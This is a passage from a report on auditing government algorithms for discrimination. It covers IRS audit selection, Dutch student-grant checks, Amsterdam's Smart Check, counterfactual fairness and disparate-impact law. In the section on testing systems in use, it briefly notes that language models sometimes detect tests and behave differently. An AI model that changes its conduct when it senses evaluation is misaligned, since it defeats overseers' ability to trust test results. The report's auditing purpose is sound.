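where $B$ means that the taxpayer is Black, $\bar{B}$ that they are not, and $F$, $S$ and $G$ are the first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose that 12% of the population is Black, and that a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times and the neighbourhood four times. The odds are then 0.136 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 3.27, which is a probability of 77%.

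The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. Even accurate probabilities would not give the audit gap directly, so Elzayn and colleagues calculated it in two ways. One method counts the taxpayer above as 0.77 of a Black person and 0.23 of a non-Black person. This gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. This method understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black.

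The other method fits a straight line to audit rates against the estimated probabilities, and gives a gap of 1.34 points. It overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with higher estimated probabilities are audited more often. That could happen if people with distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes.

If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two figures. The researchers checked the conditions using about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both conditions held, and voter records from six other states gave similar results.

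### Why the gap arose

Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low and moderate earners based on income and number of children. The IRS audited 1.45% of claimants and 0.31% of other taxpayers. The main calculation attributes about a fifth of the gap to Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often, and 70% to 73% to the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants. Other ways of dividing the gap put the second share between 32% and 83%. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023) reports that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and received 43% of the audits of claimants.

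Black claimants were audited at a higher rate than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. This was true at every level of underreporting, so underreporting alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers made the comparison using nearly 72,000 returns that the IRS had audited at random. They couldn't rely on ordinary audits, which reveal errors only on the returns the IRS selects.

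They then used the random sample to simulate different aims for the selection system, keeping the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45%.

| What the selection aims to find | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, if known exactly | 2.31% | 1.23% |
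| All underreported tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreported tax, if known exactly | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Selecting returns for total underreported tax instead of overclaimed credits reverses the gap because it finds different mistakes. When the simulation selected returns with the largest overclaimed credits, 80% of them claimed a child who did not qualify. Such errors were more common among Black claimants (27% versus 16%), and the researchers suggest that rules preventing someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child may contribute. When it selected returns with the most unpaid tax, 86% had underreported business income, and the people who underreported the most were disproportionately not Black.

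The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the researchers could publish only simulations of it. But official documents describe its main programme for these claims as a search for overclaimed credits, and the simulation with that aim produced audit rates close to the actual ones. The researchers conclude that the choice of aim was an important cause.

Prediction errors widened the gap to 1.96 points, from the 1.08 it would have been with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits. The IRS checks claims against birth records, and the records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked the father's details. A blank field can therefore act as a proxy for race too, and a tester who only swaps the values in completed fields would miss it.

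Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Switching to total underreported tax would raise the cost of these audits almost tenfold but recover more than the extra cost. In the short term, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

### What the tax authority has done since

In a letter to Congress, the IRS (2023) said that its own work had validated the study's general findings. It then cut new audits of credit claimants by 53%, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). This spared many people an audit, but it did not change the ratio between groups if the mix of selected returns stayed the same.

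The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned two machine learning trials, one of them on business expenses. It filled in many missing parental records, though fathers' details remain missing more often for Black and Hispanic claimants. TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for setting no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its selections every year.

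*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, identified another way race could affect who is audited. The IRS judges its system partly by how few audits leave the tax bill unchanged. If a taxpayer doesn't reply to its letters, the IRS normally disallows the claim and counts the audit as a success. IRS research suggests that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, so planning new audits from past results could lead the agency to audit people who don't answer letters instead of people who broke the rules. GAO also found that some risk scores, unchanged since 2001, varied by sex, which a test comparing two files that differed only in sex could have revealed.

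The more expensive audits now look harder to carry out. The IRS had 17,517 audit and collection staff in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in the 2024 financial year (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, 2026). Its research office, which also estimates taxpayers' race, lost 63 people who had worked on AI (PYMNTS, *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*, 2026). TIGTA examined five important AI systems that help choose cases and found that two had no documented impact assessment (ExecutiveGov, *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, 2026). The IRS promised to complete the missing assessments by November 2026.

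### The Dutch student grant checks

Students in the Netherlands receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO used a risk profile to choose whom to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from home. Investigators could visit students' homes unannounced and make inquiries in the neighbourhood. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* reports that the profile used three criteria: the type of education, the student's age, and the distance to the parents' address.

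None of these is ethnic origin, and changing a student's recorded origin would not have changed the score. But government-commissioned research found that all three were correlated with origin. The profile was more likely to give a high risk score to students with a non-European migration background.

DUO's developers had relied on "experiences" and "common sense", and the agency never evaluated the profile. It therefore had no good evidence that the criteria identified abuse well enough to justify their effect, even if distance might seem a sensible criterion because a student who rents a room around the corner from their parents may invite questions.

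Caseworkers then made a further selection for visits, using details such as whether a student lived alone and how much floor space each resident had. These criteria probably also correlated with origin. A test of the algorithm alone would have missed this stage.

The minister suspended the system in June 2023, and the government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. In October 2024, a court annulled a decision to withdraw one student's grant, because DUO had selected the student with a discriminatory profile. The next month, the government announced that it would reverse all decisions based on the system and repay the students. Amnesty International argues that the profile also discriminated by social and economic position, because it automatically treated vocational students as riskier. The government has not explicitly accepted this argument.

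### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition that takes proxies into account. It asks what the system would have decided if a person had belonged to a different group and everything that follows from membership had changed too. In symbols, a prediction $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

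for every possible result $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute. Here $A$ is the attribute, $X$ is the rest of the file, and $U$ stands for background factors that the attribute does not influence. The tester uses the file to infer $U$, changes the attribute, works out how the rest of the file would have changed, and runs the system again. Some studies of language models use the same name for the simpler test that changes the attribute alone.

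In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge this group.

In a simplified version, each driver's liking for red is a score equal to their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to the group. The insurer can make the price fair by subtracting those 2 points, which requires knowing the driver's race. If a tester then changes only the race field, the unfair price stays the same and passes, while the corrected price changes and fails. Testing for invariance and testing for counterfactual fairness can therefore give opposite results for the same system.

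A public agency often could not use this correction, because adjusting people's scores by race is itself a racial classification. Kusner and colleagues describe the simpler solution of using only details that the attribute does not influence. Few details in a benefits file would qualify if the attribute is race or birthplace.

The definition also requires information that nobody has. In the language example, a tester would need to know which of the 600 people born abroad who did not pass would have passed if they had been born in the country. Even if birthplace explains the whole difference in pass rates, the rates show only that between 500 and 600 of them would have passed. The number is 500 if being born abroad never helped anyone pass, and 600 if everyone who would have failed with a local birthplace passed with a foreign one. The data can't identify these people, so the tester has to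 assume a causal model and defend it.

### Is race or sex a detachable attribute?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a more fundamental objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, arguing that sex cannot be changed while everything else stays the same. A causal diagram treats sex as separate from its effects, so that one can change an arrow without changing what sex is. In their view, many of these supposed effects, such as social expectations, family roles and typical occupations, are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society.

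For example, a caseworker's note mentions that a claimant wears a headscarf. A tester changes her stated religion from Muslim to Christian, leaves the headscarf in the note, and finds that the decision stays the same. The system could still react to the headscarf. In a diagram with an arrow from religion to headscarf, this would be an indirect effect of religion. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would ask why the headscarf is not part of the religion as people practise and recognise it. Whether the system has reacted to her religion depends on what religion is as a category and what counts as unfair treatment, and testers cannot settle those questions from the data.

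This objection is strong against claims to have measured the effect of race or sex itself, but weaker against claims about the effect of a signal of either. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) suggest studying how a decision-maker responds to the perception of race or sex. The comparison starts when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, so everything earlier in the person's life can be held fixed.

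On this view, a tester who changes the name Helen Marsh to Amina Yusuf learns how the system treats the two names, not what Marsh's life would have been like in another ethnic group. An applicant can still complain about that treatment without settling what ethnicity is. But finding no effect from the change doesn't show that ethnic origin has no effect on the decisions.

### Three ways to look for proxies

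A tester can remove the excluded attribute and train a model to predict it from the rest of the file. If the model predicts it well, the file contains proxies for it. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) connects this predictability to unequal outcomes by treating the system's decision as a guess about group membership.

In the language example, guess that everyone the agency investigates was born abroad. This guess is right for 60% of the foreign-born group and 90% of the other group, an average accuracy of 75%. More generally, if a rule flags a share $p_1$ of one group and $p_2$ of another, the average accuracy of the guess is

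$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + 1 - p_2) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_1 - p_2 = 2\alpha - 1$$

If the best possible prediction of the excluded factor from the file has an average accuracy of 75%, no rule based on that file can produce a gap of more than 50 percentage points. However, the tester's model may not be the best possible, and a small gap can matter when flags are rare. The audit rates of 1.24% and 0.43% correspond to an average accuracy of only 50.4%, barely better than chance, although one rate is 2.9 times the other.

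Being able to predict an excluded factor from a case file also shows only that the information is available. Names and neighbourhoods predicted taxpayers' race fairly well, but the federal government says the IRS does not consider where a taxpayer lives when it selects returns to audit. A tester who stopped after finding those proxies would have missed the records with no father's details.

Another method is to change several connected details together, as the reporters did with Rotterdam's language variables. In the housing benefit file, the tester might change the claimant's name, previous address, employer and style of English. This can expose a system that recognises a group from a combination of clues. But the tester has to know which clues belong together and may rely on stereotypes to choose them. The test also misses any proxy the tester leaves unchanged.

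The third method is to compare results across groups, which captures the effect of every proxy at once, including those nobody has thought of. The tax study needed this method to find the gap. The method requires data on group membership, or estimates of it, and many agencies have neither. It also can't show by itself which detail caused a gap or whether the law permits using that detail.

Comparing only people who are alike in other respects may help, but the result depends on which respects the tester chooses. The agency in the opening example treats both groups identically when their language test results are the same, so a tester who adjusts for this proxy removes the gap they were looking for. The tax researchers adjusted for underreported tax, which is relevant to the purpose of an audit, and measured it with random audits. An agency that has results only from investigations it selected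 can't do this reliably.

### Proxies that the statute requires

Some proxies are facts the agency has to consider. Income differs on average between ethnic groups, but a housing benefit system that ignored income would break the law. A system that uses income would fail Kusner and colleagues' definition wherever ethnic origin influences income, even if it calculated every award correctly.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) let the user mark some details as "resolving", meaning that a protected attribute may influence the decision through them without discrimination. For an award, the statute largely determines which details are resolving. These include income and rent, but not an accent in a telephone interview.

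This is less straightforward for fraud checks. Under the tax credit's rules, it matters whether a child lives with the claimant, so the IRS must consider this when it decides the claim. But Congress did not require the IRS to look for mistakes about children before mistakes about business income. A detail can be a proper ground for refusing a payment, but concentrating checks on it needs a separate justification. The simulation is relevant to that justification because, in it, pursuing a different aim would recover more tax without auditing Black claimants more often.

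A detail can also match the excluded attribute so closely that the law treats using it as direct discrimination. In the swimming pool case, pensionable age depended on sex. Suppose the council had set the price using software with a field for whether a visitor had reached that age. Changing only the sex field would not have changed the price, so the software would have passed a test for the sex discrimination that the House of Lords found.

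### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 treats indirect discrimination as a separate concept. It occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The body using the criterion can defend it by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving that aim. The directive covers social security but not differences of treatment based on nationality.

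Indirect discrimination does not require intent. In *D.H. v Czech Republic* (2007), schools had used psychological tests to place children in special schools. According to the applicants' figures, about 50% of Roma pupils in the city of Ostrava were in such schools, compared with 2% of others. The European Court of Human Rights found indirect discrimination without asking whether officials meant to disadvantage Roma children. According to Amnesty International, the court requires "very weighty reasons" to justify a difference in treatment based on race.

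Britain's Equality Act has a similar rule. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the civil servants did not have to explain the difference, although the employer could still try to justify the test. A claimant challenging an opaque system may therefore not have to identify the proxy if they have good figures for each group.

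### The dispute over disparate impact in the United States

American lawyers call a similar idea disparate impact. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C. police failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that this result alone did not violate equal protection, because a violation requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. A taxpayer who challenged the audit gap on constitutional grounds would also have to prove such a purpose.

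Federal regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 used to go further, prohibiting states, cities and other recipients of federal money from using methods of administration with a discriminatory effect. An executive order in April 2025 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Department of Justice (2025) repealed its disparate-impact regulations on 10 December. The Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June. Individuals had been unable to sue under the Justice Department's rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so the main practical loss is federal enforcement.

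The Justice Department argues that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. It adds that fear of liability pushes organisations to monitor race and adjust their decisions to produce balanced results, which may be unconstitutional. The argument has some merit, since the insurance example shows that one way to remove a proxy's effect is to treat people differently by race. But the tax study suggests that changing what a system looks for can reduce a racial gap without giving the system anyone's race.

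Supporters of disparate-impact law reply that intent is hard to prove and that neutral rules can hide it. Machine learning strengthens this reply because a model can use a proxy that no official chose.

Disparate impact remains part of American law. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a dispute over how a Texas agency distributed tax credits for housing, the Supreme Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act. That decision still stands, and state laws still apply, as Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. The claimant has to show that a particular policy caused the gap between groups, so figures for each group are not enough. Changing one criterion and running the system again could provide evidence of the cause.

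Under the federal housing department's 2013 rule, the claimant first had to show a discriminatory effect. The defendant then had to show that the practice was necessary for a legitimate interest. In the third step, the claimant could still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. In January 2026, the department proposed to withdraw its rules on discriminatory effects and leave the question to the courts, according to National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation* (2026). The tax simulation illustrates the kind of evidence that the third step calls for, although the Fair Housing Act does not cover tax audits.

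Credit law has changed in the same direction. A federal rule in force since 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from the regulations on equal access to credit. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that the parties to one challenge will file arguments until January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes another challenge, which two organisations began in October.

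Choosing a neutral criterion in order to disadvantage a racial group remains unlawful, and a large gap can be evidence of that purpose. The law firm Pillsbury notes that in July 2025 the Attorney General advised recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria, which is hard to reconcile with the later repeal. But keeping a criterion after measuring a gap does not necessarily prove a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a preference for veterans in state jobs although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The legislature knew the preference would exclude women, but the Court required proof that it had acted because of that effect, not merely in spite of it.

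## Does a result obtained before deployment hold in use?

Amsterdam built a welfare model without demographic inputs, checked how its errors were distributed across groups, corrected the imbalance it found, and then tried the model on real applications. In that trial, the errors were imbalanced in the opposite direction. The city gave journalists its code and several versions of the model, so it is possible to follow what happened in some detail.

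### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and refer suspicious ones to investigators, who may request bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them.

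The model scored each application on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality, age, and postcode, which can be a proxy for ethnic origin. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which shows staff how much each input added to a score. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model flagged any application scoring above 0.56.

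For the first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers' mistakes, by contrast, had affected women and Dutch nationals more.

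"Wrongly flagged" can mean several things, and the choice affects which group seems worse off. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
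| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

### How the reweighting worked

The model had learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could have picked up the investigators' prejudices. To correct this, the city gave some of those files more influence than others during training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula. A file from group $s$ with label $c$ receives the weight

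$$w(s,c) = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s,c)}$$

which is how common that combination would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is.

Suppose there are 1,000 training files, half from people of Western nationality and half from others. Staff have marked 200 of the Western files and 300 of the non-Western files as worth investigating. If nationality and label were unrelated, each of the four combinations would contain 250 files. Each file's weight is 250 divided by the actual number of files in its combination. This gives 0.83 for marked non-Western files and unmarked Western files, and 1.25 for the other two combinations. The city also weighted the first two combinations down and the other two up. It used nationality only to set the weights, so the model never received it.

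After the city tried to correct the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, the model wrongly flagged nearly the same share of both groups. The city did not try to correct any other gap, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

Ionescu and colleagues found in simulations that reweighting can also achieve equality at one group's expense. When a minority group had more true cases than the majority, the reweighted model missed 6 percentage points more of the minority's cases. About three-quarters of the apparent improvement in equality came from these extra misses. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it would not have exposed the problem. In a fraud check, a missed case spares somebody an investigation, so the harm would be distributed differently than in the medical uses Ionescu and colleagues had in mind.

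### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The measure was the same as before, so it does not explain the reversal. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate.

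The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published the counts behind its conclusion, but the city's caution about bias has some basis. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 22% between women and men about one time in eight. That falls to about one time in 30 if the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men.

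These comparisons measured the model's errors across groups of real people, so none of them was an invariance test. Because the model used neither nationality nor gender, both versions would have passed a test that changed only those details. They would have passed it again in use, but the test would not have predicted the pilot's results.

European privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the reporters designed tests for the city to run and received only totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. It also admitted that staff used subjective judgment to decide which applications were worth investigating, which may explain part of the shift between the trials.

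Accounts differ about when the project ended. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry, gives September 2023, which is probably when the pilot ended. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the project, and the city council agreed in April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the decision to autumn 2024, nearly a year after its reporting began. The reporters requested the city's records in January 2023, so 2024 is almost certainly an error for 2023.

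The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultants Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### One model, one population, one threshold

Nobody has established why the errors reversed. Lighthouse Reports has a better explanation for the excess of flags: the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. Staff had marked more than half of the files in the training data as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in normal work.

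Even if the model and threshold stay the same, the share of flags that are right depends on how many applications need investigating. For example, a model might flag 70% of the applications that need investigating and 30% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications need investigating, it flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly, so 70% of its flags are right. If only 70 need investigating, it flags 49 correctly and 279 wrongly, so 15% of its flags are right. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of wrong flags, but it would not necessarily make them equal between groups, because the people just above the new threshold may differ from those just above the old one.

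The flip rate in an invariance test also depends on the population of cases. Suppose a change of name alters the decision in 10% of borderline housing benefit claims and in no others. If 5% of the test files are borderline, the flip rate is 0.5%. If rents and wages then change so that 30% of claims are borderline, the flip rate rises to 3%, even though the system has not changed.

A test result applies only to the model version, population of files and threshold used in the test. An agency that publishes a flip rate should state all three, and shouldn't rely on the rate after any of them has changed.

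### When a supplier changes the model

Amsterdam controlled its own model, but a language model that an agency uses on a supplier's computers may change without the agency's involvement. *Auditing a Moving Target* describes a test in which models decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 offered more to founders with French names than to those with white American names. A year later, under the same model name, including its version date, that difference had disappeared, and the advantage of having attended an elite university had shrunk by about a fifth.

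Taken together, the nine differences the study measured had changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005), though no single change passed the strictest test. Another run five weeks later showed no further detectable change, which makes it less likely that ordinary variation between runs explains the earlier changes.

Suppliers also replace models altogether. In a study of private investment decisions, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to receive funding with DeepSeek's 2025 model, and those funded received about €30,000 more. With its 2026 replacement, they were 33 points more likely to receive funding, but those funded received only about €9,000 more. If a benefits system changed in this way, a tester who compared only the size of awards would see the gap shrink and miss that the gap in approval rates had grown. Preferring elite universities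 may be lawful in private investment, but public agencies can buy models from the same suppliers.

Updating a model can change how it judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how models marked essays before and after five version changes. All five changed how severely the models marked, some making them harsher and others more lenient, even among models from the same supplier.

Agencies may get little warning before a supplier withdraws a model. None of the suppliers covered by *Auditing a Moving Target* promised a year's notice, and OpenAI gave three months for GPT-4.1 although its policy said six. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that suppliers can also change a system's hidden instructions, its safety filters or the way it routes requests without changing the model's name. None of the nine suppliers they examined published enough for an outsider to verify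 that the model in service was the one that had been evaluated for safety. An agency can avoid most of these surprises by running a downloadable model on its own machines, but it then has to maintain the model itself.

### Changes made by the agency and its users

An agency's own changes can also invalidate a pass. If the agency adds an instruction to check that every document is genuine, the system may start to hold claims that mention unfamiliar employers or names. If it adds a question about place of birth to the claim form, every new file will contain an excluded attribute that no earlier test pair varied. A new kind of case, such as claims from refugees with translated tenancy agreements, has a similar effect.

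Outcomes can drift even without a known change to the software. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of jobseekers and vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, with no documented retraining or deliberate correction.

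Shortlisting rates for both sexes had roughly halved over the same period. That alone would have cut the gap to a little over 3 points, so something else probably contributed. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the other cause was the candidates, the platform or the staff, and about a quarter of the records did not give the person's gender. The platform let staff filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded when they did so. The search software could have passed every name test while staff excluded women from the results.

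### The caseworker who sees the name

In Amsterdam's pilot, an investigator checked every flagged application before a full investigation began, and other staff could refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city trained staff not to trust the model too much. But an official who disregards the score may rely on other details in the file, including the applicant's name, which the model did not use.

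Suppose a fraud model sends two claims for checking that are identical except for the claimant's name, Helen Marsh on one and Amina Yusuf on the other. If officials dismiss 60% of such referrals under the name Marsh and 40% under the name Yusuf, the name affects who is investigated even though the model's flip rate is zero. To test the whole process, the agency could give copies of the file to many officials, choosing the name on each copy at random. Each official should see only one version, because they would recognise the file the second time. The agency would then compare the dismissal rates for the two names.

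Officials can also improve on a model. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in which American child protection teams decided which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. It also led them to investigate low-scoring Black children less often, at rates similar to those for other low-scoring children. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so that result is less certain. Nobody could have predicted either effect by testing the score alone.

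Staff may also respond in ways the designers did not expect. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave employment caseworkers predictions of how long jobseekers would be out of work, hoping to direct more effort to those at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way. Some departures from a prediction are sensible because, as Rambjer (2025) points out in *Prediction versus Discretion*, the jobseeker most at risk is not always the one a training programme would help most.

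### Testing a system while it is in use

An agency can keep running invariance tests after deployment on copies of live files, using the system's current instructions and threshold. The results must stay out of the claimants' records. Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so a model that passes on artificial files may still fail on real claims. Using copies of live files makes detection less likely but does not rule it out.

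*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set. Because the fixed files stay the same, any change in their results beyond ordinary noise must come from the system. The fresh files include new kinds of claim. For the fixed set, the paper defines a drift statistic,

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ gives to file $x$. If 40 of 1,000 files get a different outcome after an update, $D$ is 4%. The new outcomes may be better, so somebody has to inspect them. The statistic also can't replace the flip rate. A stricter version might refuse 40 more claims under either name, which would raise $D$ and leave the flip rate unchanged.

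*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatically blocking any new version that fails set standards until somebody has reviewed it. This works only if the agency knows that the version is new. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, offer a way to detect changes that the supplier does not announce. They repeatedly request a single token from the model and check whether its average log probability has shifted. The method can detect a change as small as one step of further training and costs a thousandth as much as existing methods. It shows only that the model has changed, so the agency would still have to run the full test to learn whether the change affects claimants.

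Running that test usually costs less than getting the altered pairs approved. At one cent per file, 3,000 pairs cost $60 to run, but approving them takes 500 hours if someone who knows the law spends ten minutes on each. The fixed pairs need approval only once, unless the law changes, while 200 fresh pairs a month would take about 33 hours. If none of those 200 pairs shows a changed decision, the result supports only an upper bound of 1.5% on the rate of changes. The agency can pool several months of results to tighten that bound only if the system and the mix of files have stayed much the same.

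Privacy limits what an agency can do with the copies. Live files may contain medical reports and bank statements, and each copy is another record to protect. Using an outside language model to edit them would spread the information further. But swapping names doesn't require the agency to collect claimants' ethnic origin. In Amsterdam's arrangement, outsiders write the tests and the agency runs them. This keeps the files inside the agency, but the outsiders have to trust the totals it reports.

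The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Galdón-Clavell notes that the organisations using the systems hold much of the data needed for this, and that a package agreed in May 2026 confirmed that the high-risk rules are postponed to 2 December 2027.

Testing live files, unlike testing invented ones, also makes the agency responsible for following up on doubtful decisions. If changing the name on a copy of a real claim changes the decision, the agency has reason to doubt the original decision and would find it hard to justify leaving it in place without having an official review the claim.

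## What must be added to show that a system follows its statute?

A benefit system that refuses every claim has a flip rate of zero. It gives Helen Marsh and Amina Yusuf the same answer, regardless of spelling or document order. It will keep passing invariance tests after every update, even though it breaks the housing benefit regulations whenever a claimant qualifies.

"Do I Qualify?", a public website in Pennsylvania, predicts whether a household can get each of five benefits. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi, 2024) describes an audit by Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic, who wrote their own program from the state's benefit rules and then entered households from census data into the website. The website rejected every household for subsidised child care, although at least 4.6% were potentially eligible. Changing a legally irrelevant detail of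 each household and comparing the results would not have exposed the fault, because both versions would have been rejected. Escher and Banovic found it because they had independently worked out who should qualify.

A system that follows its statute relies on no excluded ground, considers every ground the statute requires, and applies the law correctly to the facts. Invariance tests provide evidence only about excluded grounds. The system that refuses everyone does well on these tests, but it never considers a claimant's income or applies the formula.

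### A required ground that the software skipped

In Australia, people who claim unemployment benefit must look for work and attend appointments. Until April 2022, officials had to reduce or cancel the payments of people who persistently failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials discretion, which meant they had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the agencies had not updated their software to reflect the amendment, and the software kept cancelling payments automatically. The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people before the department paused them in July 2024. The agencies' own quality checks had missed the error.

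Swapping names would have missed this fault too. A sensitivity test, which changes a relevant fact, would have had a better chance of finding it. The tester could take files that lead to cancellation and add a hardship, such as a threatened eviction, that doesn't excuse the missed appointments but might persuade an official to keep paying. One unchanged decision would prove little, but if the system still cancelled the payment in all of 200 varied files, whatever hardship the tester added, that would be strong evidence that it didn't consider hardship.

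### Testing tax software against tax law

The most developed sensitivity tests for legal software come from Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues, who examined the 2018 to 2021 versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free program for preparing American tax returns. With legal and tax experts, they read the tax authority's forms and guidance and turned the conditions and examples into 16 metamorphic relations. Three of them are:

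- Blindness: if two taxpayers differ only in that one is blind, the blind taxpayer's refund must be at least as large, because the law allows blind people a larger deduction.
- Income limit: in 2020, a married couple filing jointly with an income above $56,844 could not receive the Earned Income Tax Credit, so entering a credit on their return must not change their refund.
- Medical expenses: taxpayers can deduct only the part of these expenses that exceeds 7.5% of their income, so entering a smaller amount must not change the refund.

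If $F$ is the refund, $I$ the couple's income and $c$ the credit they enter, the income limit becomes

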